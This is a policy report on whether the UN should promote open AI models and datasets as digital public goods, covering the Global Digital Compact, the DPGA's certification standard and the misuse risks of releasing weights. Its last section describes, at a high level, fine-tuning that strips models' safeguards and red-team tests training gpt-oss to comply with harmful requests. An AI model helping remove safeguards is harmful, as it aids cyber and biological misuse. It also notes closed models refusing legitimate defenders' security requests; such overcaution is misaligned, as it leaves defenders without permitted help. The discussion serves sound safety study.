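# Should the UN promote open-source AI models and datasets as digital public goods?

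## What has the UN committed to on open AI?

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. It covers internet access, online safety, data and artificial intelligence (AI). In it, states commit to develop, disseminate and maintain several kinds of open technology for the good of all society by 2030. They list "safe and secure" open-source software, open standards, open data and "open artificial intelligence models". The Compact classes such models as digital public goods if they comply with the law and do no harm. The UN uses that term for open software, data, AI, standards and content that serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 development goals that member states set for 2030.

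The Compact does not define an open AI model or set a budget for this commitment. How much the UN has promised therefore depends on what "open" means, how the wording got into the text, and what UN bodies have done with it since.

### What an open model contains

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model predicts its training data (text, images, code) well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. They can also alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a new language or task, but it can also weaken the safeguards that the developer built in, such as a refusal to help with dangerous requests.

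An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. If its developer keeps the training data and code private, outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it or check what data it was trained on. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* cites an OECD count in which more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large, broadly trained models that underpin many applications) were open-weight in 2025.

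Open-source AI is a more demanding term, meaning AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share. People disagree about whether this requires public training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024 that requires developers to release the weights and code and describe the training data in detail, but not to publish the data. Critics in the free-software movement replied that nobody can properly study a model without its training data. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025) treats the term "open-source AI" as a misleading legacy of software and uses degrees of openness instead. Loose vocabulary also leaves room for openwashing, which is calling a model open while withholding important parts of it or restricting its use.

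The dispute over data matters less for preventing misuse than for auditing models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a body of 40 experts that the General Assembly established in 2025, compares four degrees of openness. It rates outsiders' control as none for a proprietary model, medium for an open-weight one, medium to high for an open-source one, and highest where the whole development process is open. It rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for all three open kinds. Publishing the training data, then, helps outsiders audit and reproduce a model, but the developer has already lost most of its control over misuse by releasing the weights.

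### A free model and its costs

In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that it is impractical to stop people from using it. The light from a lighthouse is the textbook case. Downloadable model weights come close to meeting both conditions. A million people can copy the same file without using it up, and although a licence may forbid some users or uses, the model's owner will struggle to enforce it after the download.

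Running the model, however, requires chips and skilled staff. A health ministry might download a model with 70 billion weights to answer patients' questions in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the weights alone fill 140 gigabytes of memory, so the ministry needs at least two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. (Compressing the weights reduces the memory needed but also lowers quality somewhat.) While the ministry is using those chips, nobody else can, and their owner can refuse access or charge for it. The ministry also needs engineers to run the system and Tigrinya-speaking clinicians to test it. The United Nations panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

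The scarce inputs are also unevenly distributed. The Panel estimates that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. A UN policy that provided only free files would leave most of the cost to the countries least able to afford it.

### How AI models entered the Compact

Digital public goods were on the UN agenda before the current generation of AI. *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, the 2019 report of the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, recommended that a broad alliance including the UN create a platform for sharing digital public goods and pooling data sets, with respect for privacy. In response, Norway, Sierra Leone, the UN children's agency UNICEF and iSPIRT, an Indian think tank for the software industry, founded the Digital Public Goods Alliance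 (DPGA) later that year. The Alliance is not a UN body, but the UN has endorsed it and some UN agencies take part. The Alliance keeps a registry of digital public goods, and a project must meet the nine requirements of its DPG Standard to be listed.

In June 2020 the Secretary-General followed with a *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, which supplied the definition of digital public goods still in use. It covers open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content that adhere to privacy and other applicable laws and best practices and do no harm. It therefore included AI models more than two years before ChatGPT, when debate about releasing the weights of powerful general-purpose models had hardly begun. The later wording is based on this definition, which was written mainly with shared software and data in mind.

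The Secretary-General proposed a Global Digital Compact in 2021. In the United Nations policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (May 2023), he named the DPGA among the partnerships working on shared digital infrastructure and called for urgent investment in "data commons", which pool data and digital infrastructure across borders. The ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden first led the talks among governments, and the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia took over in October 2023, as Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* records. The Swedish and Zambian ambassadors published the first full text, the zero draft, on 1 April 2024.

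The zero draft, which Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces in full, no longer lists AI models among digital public goods. Its paragraph on digital public goods covers open-source software, platforms, data, standards and content, and its 2030 commitment covers only software, platforms and standards. States negotiated revisions over the following months, and the text they adopted in September differs from the zero draft on several points.

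| Subject | Zero draft, April 2024 | Adopted text, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open AI models | Absent | Present in the description of digital public goods and in the 2030 commitment |
| Open data | In the description of digital public goods and in a separate pledge to enable open data and data commons; absent from the 2030 commitment on open-source goods | In the description and the 2030 commitment; the separate pledge concerns "open data initiatives" |
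| "Safe and secure" | Precedes open-source software, platforms and standards | Precedes the longer list, with data and AI models in it |
| DPG Standard | States recognise it as an enabler of investment and cooperation | No mention |
| Money for AI | A global fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025 | A request to the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options, with no sum |

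The words "safe and secure" were already in the zero draft, when the commitment covered only software and standards. AI models were added later, so the phrase did not originate as a concession to people worried about open AI, though it can be read as one. Grammatically, it may apply to the whole list or only to the first item. The adopted text gives no test for whether an open model is safe and does not name anyone to apply one.

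The drafts do not name the delegations behind particular words, so it is unclear which government asked for AI models to be restored or for the DPG Standard to be removed. Civil-society submissions show some of what outside groups wanted. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), the human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital proposed one small change to the commitment on open-source software, replacing "multistakeholder cooperation" with "a multistakeholder approach", but states kept "cooperation". The organisation did not ask to change "safe and secure" or to add AI models. It argued that work on monitoring risks and setting standards grounded in human rights should come before any global fund to widen access to AI, since otherwise the UN might help to transfer technology without the means to judge it.

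Other critics thought the Compact promised too little. Contributors to Bot Populi, a publication on digital justice, wrote that the fourth revision's commitments did not match its lofty ambitions. They objected that its plan for building AI capacity confined developing countries to importing models and customising them with local data. They wanted public money, including for foundation models built for the public good, and a publicly funded research institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

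As the talks went on, the wording became vaguer on money and certification. A request for options replaced a sum and a date, and states removed the only existing standard for what counts as a digital public good from the text. The wording on AI models became more explicit, though it still lacked a definition. The idea of adapting imported models dates from the zero draft, whose fund was meant to support applying "existing AI models to localized data sets". The adopted text goes a little further in its passage on capacity-building, where states undertake to increase access to open AI models, open training data and computing power, and to facilitate the training of models.

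A General Assembly text uses even looser wording. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *A UN resolution in favor of ICTs for Sustainable Development*, digital public goods under that text "may include" open AI models that adhere to international and domestic laws. This summary does not include the condition that they do no harm.

### What UN bodies have said since

Days before the Compact's adoption, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which concentrated on data and capacity. One of its guiding principles is that AI governance should develop in step with data governance and the promotion of data commons. Its seven recommendations include a global fund for AI, to help countries that lack computing power and other inputs, and a global framework for AI training data, with common standards on where data come from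 and how developers may use them. The seven do not include a call for developers to publish model weights.

By early 2025, the network of technology officials from UN agencies had adopted eight UN Open Source Principles for software development. The first, "open by default", makes open source the standard approach for projects. Others cover contributing back to shared projects, security by design, reuse and documentation. None sets a rule on model weights or training data.

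The General Assembly took up open AI again in August 2025, when it adopted without a vote the resolution that set up the Scientific Panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists "the development of open-source software, open data and open artificial intelligence models" as one of the Dialogue's themes, without the qualifier "safe and secure". Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is a separate theme. In planning the first session, the United Nations placed that theme in one cluster and grouped open models with capacity-building in another, under the heading of bridging AI divides. This arrangement treats openness as a matter of access for poorer countries and gives nobody the task of asking which open models are safe enough to promote.

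The Scientific Panel did bring the two together in its preliminary report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July 2026. A comprehensive report is to follow in 2027. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, their report does not represent the UN's views, and their mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

In its report, the UN panel calls open-source AI "a critical pillar of the modern technological landscape". It finds that developers in the global South have adapted open-weight models to predict crop yields and to support medical imaging at the point of care. A country that runs such a model itself can keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot revoke its access. Outsiders can also inspect the model, which may help public trust. However, the panel does not quantify how much these benefits depended on openness, and elsewhere in the report it attributes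 good results in health and farming largely to local institutions, follow-up care and trained staff. It also uses its terms loosely. Its history of "open-source" AI runs from BLOOM, a collaborative model from 2022, through Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, but the same passage describes Llama as open-weight.

The Panel warns that developers cannot recall an open model after releasing it, see how people use it or step in when they misuse it. It describes a safety and security gap between open and closed models, and considers it important to close that gap as open-weight models reach capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure. It also considers it important to measure a model's safety before publication, and suggests that bodies like the UN could coordinate safety benchmarks and standards. It does not recommend banning open release or campaigning for it.

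The resolution confines the Panel to non-military matters, and its members left the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain out of this assessment. They also say they cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the risk from non-state actors using these technologies maliciously.

A week after the report came out, the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva, on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.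 At the opening, co-chair Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador, urged states to start turning AI into "a global public good", with safety by design and human oversight. In practice, many countries face a choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) observes.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging convergence identified in the co-chairs' summary: the promise of AI for development; persistent divides in computing power, data and skills; the protection of human rights, especially children's; and the need for international cooperation. Open models appear in none of the four. The closest reference is the co-chairs' call for "access to relevant technologies and resources", which either an open model or a subsidised subscription to a closed one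 could satisfy. The co-chairs also hold that countries need capacity and "not access alone". A second session will follow in New York in May 2027.

### Five things "promote" can mean

Calls for the UN to promote open AI run together at least five activities, and the texts support them to very different degrees.

The UN could certify that a given model or data set meets a standard. The Compact gives rough criteria (openness, legality, no harm) but no procedure, and states removed the clause that would have recognised the DPG Standard. The DPGA continues to certify systems, with UN encouragement but without a mandate from the Compact.

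Funding for data and computing power has by far the firmest basis in the UN texts. In the Compact, states commit to invest more in digital public goods, particularly in developing countries, and to widen access to training data and computing. The Advisory Body proposed a fund for this purpose. The UN panel finds that more than 1,000 languages have the foundations for inclusion in AI systems but remain unserved, and that including them will take targeted investment and public datasets. However, the texts do not guarantee any money, because all contributions are voluntary.

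UN agencies could also use open AI in their own programmes, such as an open model for a health or farming service. The Open Source Principles support this approach for software. It is reasonable to infer that they extend to models, but they do not specify whether an open-weight model with secret training data would qualify.

In the Compact, states promised to develop and share some open models that benefit society, which still allows others to stay closed. They did not go further and declare openness a norm. Such a norm would make open release the expected course for AI in general, and closed models would need a justification.

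Last, the UN could urge companies to release the weights of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The negotiators made no such call, and neither the Advisory Body in its recommendations nor the Scientific Panel in its first report has made one since. An advocate might cite the promise to "disseminate" open AI models, but that promise binds states, to the extent that it binds anyone, and on the more natural reading it covers only models that are safe and secure. When the negotiators wanted something from technology companies, they addressed them directly, as they did on human rights and online safety.

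## Why does the Digital Public Goods Alliance back open AI, and what meets its standard?

The Compact does not define which open models deserve promotion, but the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) has a test in its DPG Standard. Since May 2025, the DPGA has accepted applications to list AI systems in its registry. In practice, an AI system means a model together with its data, code and documentation.

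The DPGA's case for openness is broader than this test. On its website, the DPGA argues that any country can adopt and customise open technology, and that governments gain control and avoid lock-in to one supplier. Its *DPGs for AI Collection* adds that open AI lowers barriers to adoption and reduces systemic bias. DPGA staff also stress that outsiders can audit open systems. The evidence differs from claim to claim.

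### Testing the case for openness

The DPGA's best evidence of uptake comes from ordinary software. In November 2026, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) published a study of where public authorities use 18 software products from its registry, none of them AI systems. It found 244 active deployments in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Nearly 40% of the deployments were still in the pilot or implementation phase. The DPGA warns that these figures are a poor proxy for development impact, and they cannot show whether a government saved money. They do show that many poorer countries will adopt free software that they can run themselves.

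AI models cost more to run than most software. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that open-weight models often remain "inert for most users", who need expensive hardware or a commercial hosting service to run them. Research funders sometimes pay for training a model but seldom for running one. The DPGA responds by favouring small models built for one task. At two bytes per weight, a model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop, whereas the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier Tigrinya example needs two data-centre chips. However, small models do less, and a ministry with few queries may still pay less for a subscription to a closed service than for its own engineers.

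The claim about local adaptation is stronger, particularly for languages that companies have little reason to serve. A policymaker interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a UN University study (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), pointed to Pacific languages with a few thousand speakers and "basically no market value". An open model lets a university or ministry add such a language without waiting for the developer. They still need text and recordings to train it on, which are scarce whether the model is open or closed.

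Developers of closed models are also working on the shortage of language data. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation launched a coalition of 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to improve AI in underrepresented languages. Pollard (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* that it aims to reach more than 3 billion people in five years. Google has separately funded the collection of over 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. Open datasets can therefore improve closed models too, and the case for funding them does not depend on releasing model weights. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Reflections from AI Impact Summit 2026* calls for public investment in open datasets because the market undersupplies them.

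How far outsiders can check a model depends on what its developer releases. With the weights, a researcher can test how the model behaves. The researcher usually needs the training data to establish whether the model was trained on private medical records or on the questions in an exam used to grade it. Someone must also do the checking. Stinckwich and colleagues cite research showing that tools for explaining AI mainly serve engineers debugging their own models, and they recommend funding evaluation teams in developing countries before those countries adopt open systems.

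Independence is the most contested of the four claims. A country that holds a copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices or shuts down, but it may still depend on foreign chips, hosting and future versions. Openness can also help the largest companies, which it is meant to restrain. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means for the Future* argues that they get open software and data, and the volunteer labour behind them, as free inputs. The DPGA partly agrees. *Navigating the Paradox of Open* (Gimpel, 2026) describes AI companies' crawlers copying open resources on a large scale, giving nothing back and raising the running costs of projects that often rely on volunteers.

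Fuller independence takes substantial computing power. Switzerland's public universities built a language model called Apertus on a public supercomputer, with grants of ten million chip-hours a year, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*. That equals more than 1,100 specialised chips running day and night, which few developing countries could provide. The UN's Scientific Panel also cautioned in its November 2026 brief on capacity-building that access alone does not ensure benefit.

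### What an AI system must provide

*AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025) sets out the DPGA's requirements for each component of an AI system. Mirón Torres is the chief technology officer of the DPGA's secretariat.

- **Data.** Applicants must publish the data they used to train, validate and test the system. The licences must meet the Open Definition, under which anyone may use, change and share the material for any purpose.
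- **Code.** This covers the whole process, from preparing the data to running the finished model, and needs a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved.
- **Architecture.** The same licences apply to the model's design, such as the number and type of its layers.
- **Weights.** The terms must match the Initiative's definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on who may use the model or for what.
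- **Documentation.** A description of the model must cover its intended uses, performance and known weaknesses. A description of the data must cover their origin, collection and limitations.
- **Do-no-harm evidence.** Applicants must explain how they considered the effects on vulnerable groups, tested for bias and security, anticipated misuse and reduced any harms they found.

The DPGA encourages applicants to use fuller frameworks for assessing risk but does not require them. An expert group that it convened with UNICEF in 2023 recommended stricter rules on risk than the DPGA adopted. *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods* (Nordhaug, 2024) lists the group's proposals as a compulsory risk assessment for the model's intended uses, a guide to responsible use and a plan for designing in safety. The DPGA's final rules on data are stricter than the group's advice, which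 was that developers should release as much data as possible.

The harm requirement also relies on applicants' own accounts, and the published rules set no limit on a model's dangerous capabilities. If a developer released every component of a model that could help with serious cyberattacks, and openly described that danger, the component rules alone would not exclude the model. The DPGA's reviewers would have to decide whether it was still designed to do no harm.

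Apertus and Llama 3.1, a widely used open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, show how the requirements work in practice. According to their release notice, *Apertus*, Apertus's developers published their training code, dataset documentation and weights, including intermediate versions, under a permissive licence. EPFL, one of the two universities that led the work, reports in *Apertus* that the developers trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and that 40% of the data was not in English. The right-hand columns below compare what each developer released with what the DPGA requires.

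| Component | DPGA requirement | Apertus | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public and openly licensed | Documented and drawn from public sources; open licensing doubtful | Not public |
| Code | Complete and open source | Training code public under a permissive licence | Code for running the model public; full training code withheld |
| Architecture | Open source | Public under a permissive licence | Public under Meta's own licence |
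| Weights | Free to use, change and share | Yes | Downloadable, with restrictions |
| Documentation | Full accounts of model and data | Extensive for both | Good for the model, thin for the data |
| Do-no-harm evidence | Account of tests and mitigations | Includes filtering out personal data | Includes published safety tests |

Llama 3.1 clearly fails. Besides withholding the data, Meta imposes naming conditions and requires very large platforms to ask for separate permission.

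Apertus comes much closer, but the licences of its data are a problem. IDM's *Swiss Open Source AI Targets Compliance* reports that the developers used only "publicly available" data and respected websites' requests to opt out. But being able to read a newspaper article online does not give someone the right to republish it, and the developers' permissive licence covers only their own work, not other people's web pages. The OSAI Index, a European project that rates AI releases on their openness, describes Apertus as an open-data model. Whether it meets the DPGA's rule depends largely on whether "open" means that people can obtain the data or that they may legally reuse them. On a strict reading, Apertus might not qualify, even though it is one of the most open large models.

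### Three tests of openness

The DPG Standard is one of three tests in common use. Like the DPG Standard, the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition is pass-or-fail. It accepts a description of the training data in place of the data itself, provided the description would enable a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues proposed in 2024 and the Linux Foundation supports, sorts releases into three classes by which of 17 components they include and under what licences.

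| Test | Result | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| DPG Standard | Pass or fail | Must be public and openly licensed |
| Open Source AI Definition | Pass or fail | Detailed information can suffice |
| Model Openness Framework | Open Model, Open Tooling or Open Science | Required only for Open Science, the highest class |

The DPG Standard also has requirements that the other two lack, such as relevance to the Sustainable Development Goals and compliance with privacy law. Its main drawback is that it excludes many useful systems. A hospital that trains a model to detect tuberculosis usually cannot publish its patients' X-rays, so the model fails the standard even if the hospital releases everything else.

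The Initiative's definition would let the hospital describe the X-rays instead, but this weakens scrutiny because an auditor must trust the description. Stinckwich and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no test also works poorly for a service that combines an open model with closed components. One of their interviewees raised a legal problem that affects all three tests, which is that copyright may not cover model weights. If it doesn't, nobody can be sure that a licence on them will be enforceable worldwide.

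The Model Openness Framework describes such mixtures better, but the name of its lowest class, "Open Model", can mislead. A developer can earn that name without releasing any training data, and a minister who hears it may assume that outsiders have been able to examine everything.

That kind of confusion already makes openwashing easier. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Open data for public interest AI* complains that people often apply "open-source AI" to systems whose developers share the weights but disclose nothing about the data. OpenUK's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a report on the February summit in India, describes speakers using "digital public good" and "open source" so loosely that they risked creating a new form of openwashing in policy debates. These accounts and the Llama comparison show that people misuse the terms, but both organisations campaign for openness, and neither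 measures how often openwashing misleads buyers or governments.

### The UN University study

In June 2026, a study from within the UN system challenged the DPGA's strict rule. The Asian Development Bank, a DPGA member, had commissioned Stinckwich and colleagues to study what an AI system needs to qualify as a digital public good, and the UN's technology office was a partner. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 20 experts (21 according to an appendix) and surveyed 37 people recruited through targeted emails and professional networks.

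The survey respondents rated the importance of ten attributes from 1 to 5. "Freely accessible", meaning without interference from third parties, came first with an average of 4.70. "Do no harm" and privacy each scored 4.62, public benefit 4.59 and "open-source" 4.38, while "free of charge" came last with 4.03. Respondents from developing countries rated "open-source" lower than those from developed countries did (4.18 against 4.67) and "free of charge" higher (4.23 against 3.73). If a larger sample showed the same pattern, it would suggest that the intended beneficiaries care less about licences and more about price than advocates in rich countries do.

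In the study's survey, ratings for "open-source" correlated negatively with ratings for public benefit. The study concludes that a push for maximum openness can conflict with safe and beneficial outcomes. The survey cannot support that conclusion, because it recorded which attributes people considered important, not whether open systems did more or less good. It also did not ask about maximum openness, since the item read "open-source (at least to a certain extent)".

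The sample is also too small to establish even a pattern of opinion. The paper's discussion gives no size for the correlation, but if it were −0.2, a weak negative link, the 95% confidence interval with 37 respondents would run from about −0.49 to +0.13. The true link could then be moderately negative, absent or slightly positive. Ten attributes also make 45 pairs, and if none were truly related, a conventional significance test would still flag about two of them by chance.

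The interviews are more informative because the interviewees gave reasons. Nine of the 20 wanted a separate definition for AI as a digital public good, four opposed one, and seven preferred to extend the existing definition. Supporters of a separate definition argued that AI behaves less predictably than software and carries different legal risks, while opponents feared fragmented rules. One technical developer suggested that developers could increase openness in stages, starting with research papers and releasing the weights only once they understood the risks better.

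### A threshold or a scale?

Two of the ten recommendations from Stinckwich and colleagues directly challenge the DPGA. One is to use the Model Openness Framework as a common vocabulary for degrees of openness, not as a pass-or-fail test. The other is to create a route for systems that depend on sensitive, administrative or community data. A trust or similar institution could hold such data and control access, provided it had a lawful basis, rules for sharing benefits, regular reviews and clear responsibility for misuse. In the tuberculosis example, approved auditors could examine the X-rays without the hospital publishing them.

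Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) replied for the DPGA in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, two days before the study's official launch. They welcomed most of the study but insisted that openness must be a threshold, set at the Framework's highest class. They argued that open training data make the other requirements meaningful, including independence from particular suppliers and the duty to do no harm. They accepted that the rule shuts out some useful systems, but they prefer to develop ways of governing sensitive data before they consider relaxing it. Nordhaug had earlier also argued that a softer rule for AI could undermine the DPGA's category of stand-alone datasets, which must have fully open licences.

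The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. The DPGA already uses the Framework to describe components, and a scale for describing systems can coexist with a threshold for certifying them. The main question is whether controlled access to sensitive data should ever count as open enough. The hospital has a good reason to ask for an exception, but a company that only wants to protect a valuable dataset does not, and someone would have to tell the two apart. Until an institution can do that credibly, it is reasonable for the DPGA to be cautious about what it certifies, though this makes the certificate a poor guide to the full range of AI that might help a poor country.

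When Gimpel and Mirón Torres wrote, the DPGA was reviewing how its open-data rule applies to AI. It announced no outcome in its news posts up to 18 November 2026, so the 2025 rule appears to remain in force.

### How many AI systems have qualified

The UN's accounts conflict on how many AI systems have met the Standard. In the foreword to the UN University study, rector Tshilidzi Marwala wrote that "not a single AI system" had gained recognition. The UN's technology office wrote in its press release on the same study that few had (UN ODET, 2026). The Asian Development Bank's *ADB, UN Partners Release New Research on AI Systems* (2026) put the number at "very few".

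In July 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA)'s *DPG Registry* listed three AI systems among 243 entries, just over 1%. The foreword's statement that no AI system qualified was probably out of date, since the study elsewhere dates that absence to 2025, when a handful of applications were close to approval. Recognition lasts one year, after which the DPGA must reassess each entry, so the number can fall as well as rise. By November the registry had grown to 259 entries.

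A UN agency that wanted a certified AI system in mid-2026 had only three to choose from. The data rule excludes some other useful open systems, and the developers of others may not have applied.

The DPGA has since given more prominence to the materials for building AI. On 29 October 2026 it launched the DPGs for AI Collection (DPG4AI) with the UN International Computing Centre, the Open Data Institute and Digital Futures Lab. The collection features digital public goods that help people develop AI responsibly, with priority for tools that suit places with little money or computing power. Entries must already meet the DPG Standard and have evidence of real-world use. The first group includes language datasets, data infrastructure, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. Developers could use most of these as readily for closed models as for open ones.

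## Does releasing powerful model weights make serious misuse more likely?

The case against open release concerns frontier models, which can write software, carry out long tasks and answer expert questions in biology. A narrower model, such as one that identifies crop diseases, is of little use to a criminal. In cybersecurity, releasing the weights of frontier models now appears to add real risk, although nobody has measured the resulting harm. In biology, the most direct public test found only a small added risk, but it used a model from August 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since.

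### The safety argument

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that openly releasing highly capable models would help malicious users. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) make much the same argument today. The argument has four premises.

Some AI capabilities could do grave harm if misused. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that two closed models from that April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen since it began testing.

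Users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, the model refused none of them (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

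The UN's Scientific Panel points out that developers cannot take back a release or monitor what people do with the copies. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, had already warned that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" once a model is public.

All four premises are well supported, and defenders of openness accept most of them. The premises establish that the developer loses control, but not that more harm results, because an attacker might do just as well with a closed model, a search engine or existing hacking tools. Seger also sees a strong case for open models. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Seger said in October 2026 that the clearest argument for them is preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good.

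### Marginal risk

The best-known reply came from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of them were academics, but some worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta and the Open Source Initiative. They agree that release is irreversible and monitoring is weak, but note that commercial hosting services know which models they run and could help police them. They mainly argue that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

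*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step framework. A fraudster, for example, might use an open model to write convincing emails.

1. Specify the threat: who attacks whom, and by what means.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Fraudsters already write such emails by hand or with closed chatbots.
3. Examine the existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on payments.
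4. Show what the open model adds, for instance more victims per fraudster.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Researchers had covered different steps of the risk assessment and made different assumptions, which helps explain why they disagreed so sharply. For example, a study showing that a chatbot will reveal dangerous information provides little evidence of marginal risk if the same information is easy to find online.

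They also set out benefits, only some of which appear in the DPGA's case. If thousands of services depend on one closed model, a single flaw in it can affect them all, whereas people adapt open models in many different ways. Scientists can repeat an experiment on a model they hold, but not on one that a company has retired. Open models also let more people decide what a model should and should not say. But Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of open models usually lack the usage records that help closed developers improve theirs.

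Open models can also help defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter on the education site deeplearning.ai, recounts an accidental cyberattack by OpenAI on the AI company Hugging Face. Closed models failed to help, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. The letter also describes a similar experience at the writer's own company, where leading closed models refused security requests. These are only two cases, but they show a drawback of strict safeguards, which cannot always distinguish defenders from attackers.

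In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues gave automated detection of software flaws as an example of low marginal risk. This example has held up worse than their others, though they recognised that the risk would change as models and defences did.

### Testing what an attacker could do

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero without damaging its general ability. They then trained it in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking exercises.

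Even after this, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it led by a single point. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold.

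The design is sound because it tests the model an attacker would end up with. The researchers did not retrain rival models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the reassuring result on hacking dates from 2025, when even the best models struggled to carry out a complex attack from start to finish.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge by filtering its training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, on about 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter dropped any document with two or more terms associated with biological threats, which removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In a milder version, a second program rechecked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

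The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times longer than models with earlier safeguards, and lost no unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined supplying such information with fine-tuning. The models were also small, and the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

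How thoroughly developers filter training data seems to matter. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

Filtering has worked less well against hacking. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it launched in October 2026. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain over K3.

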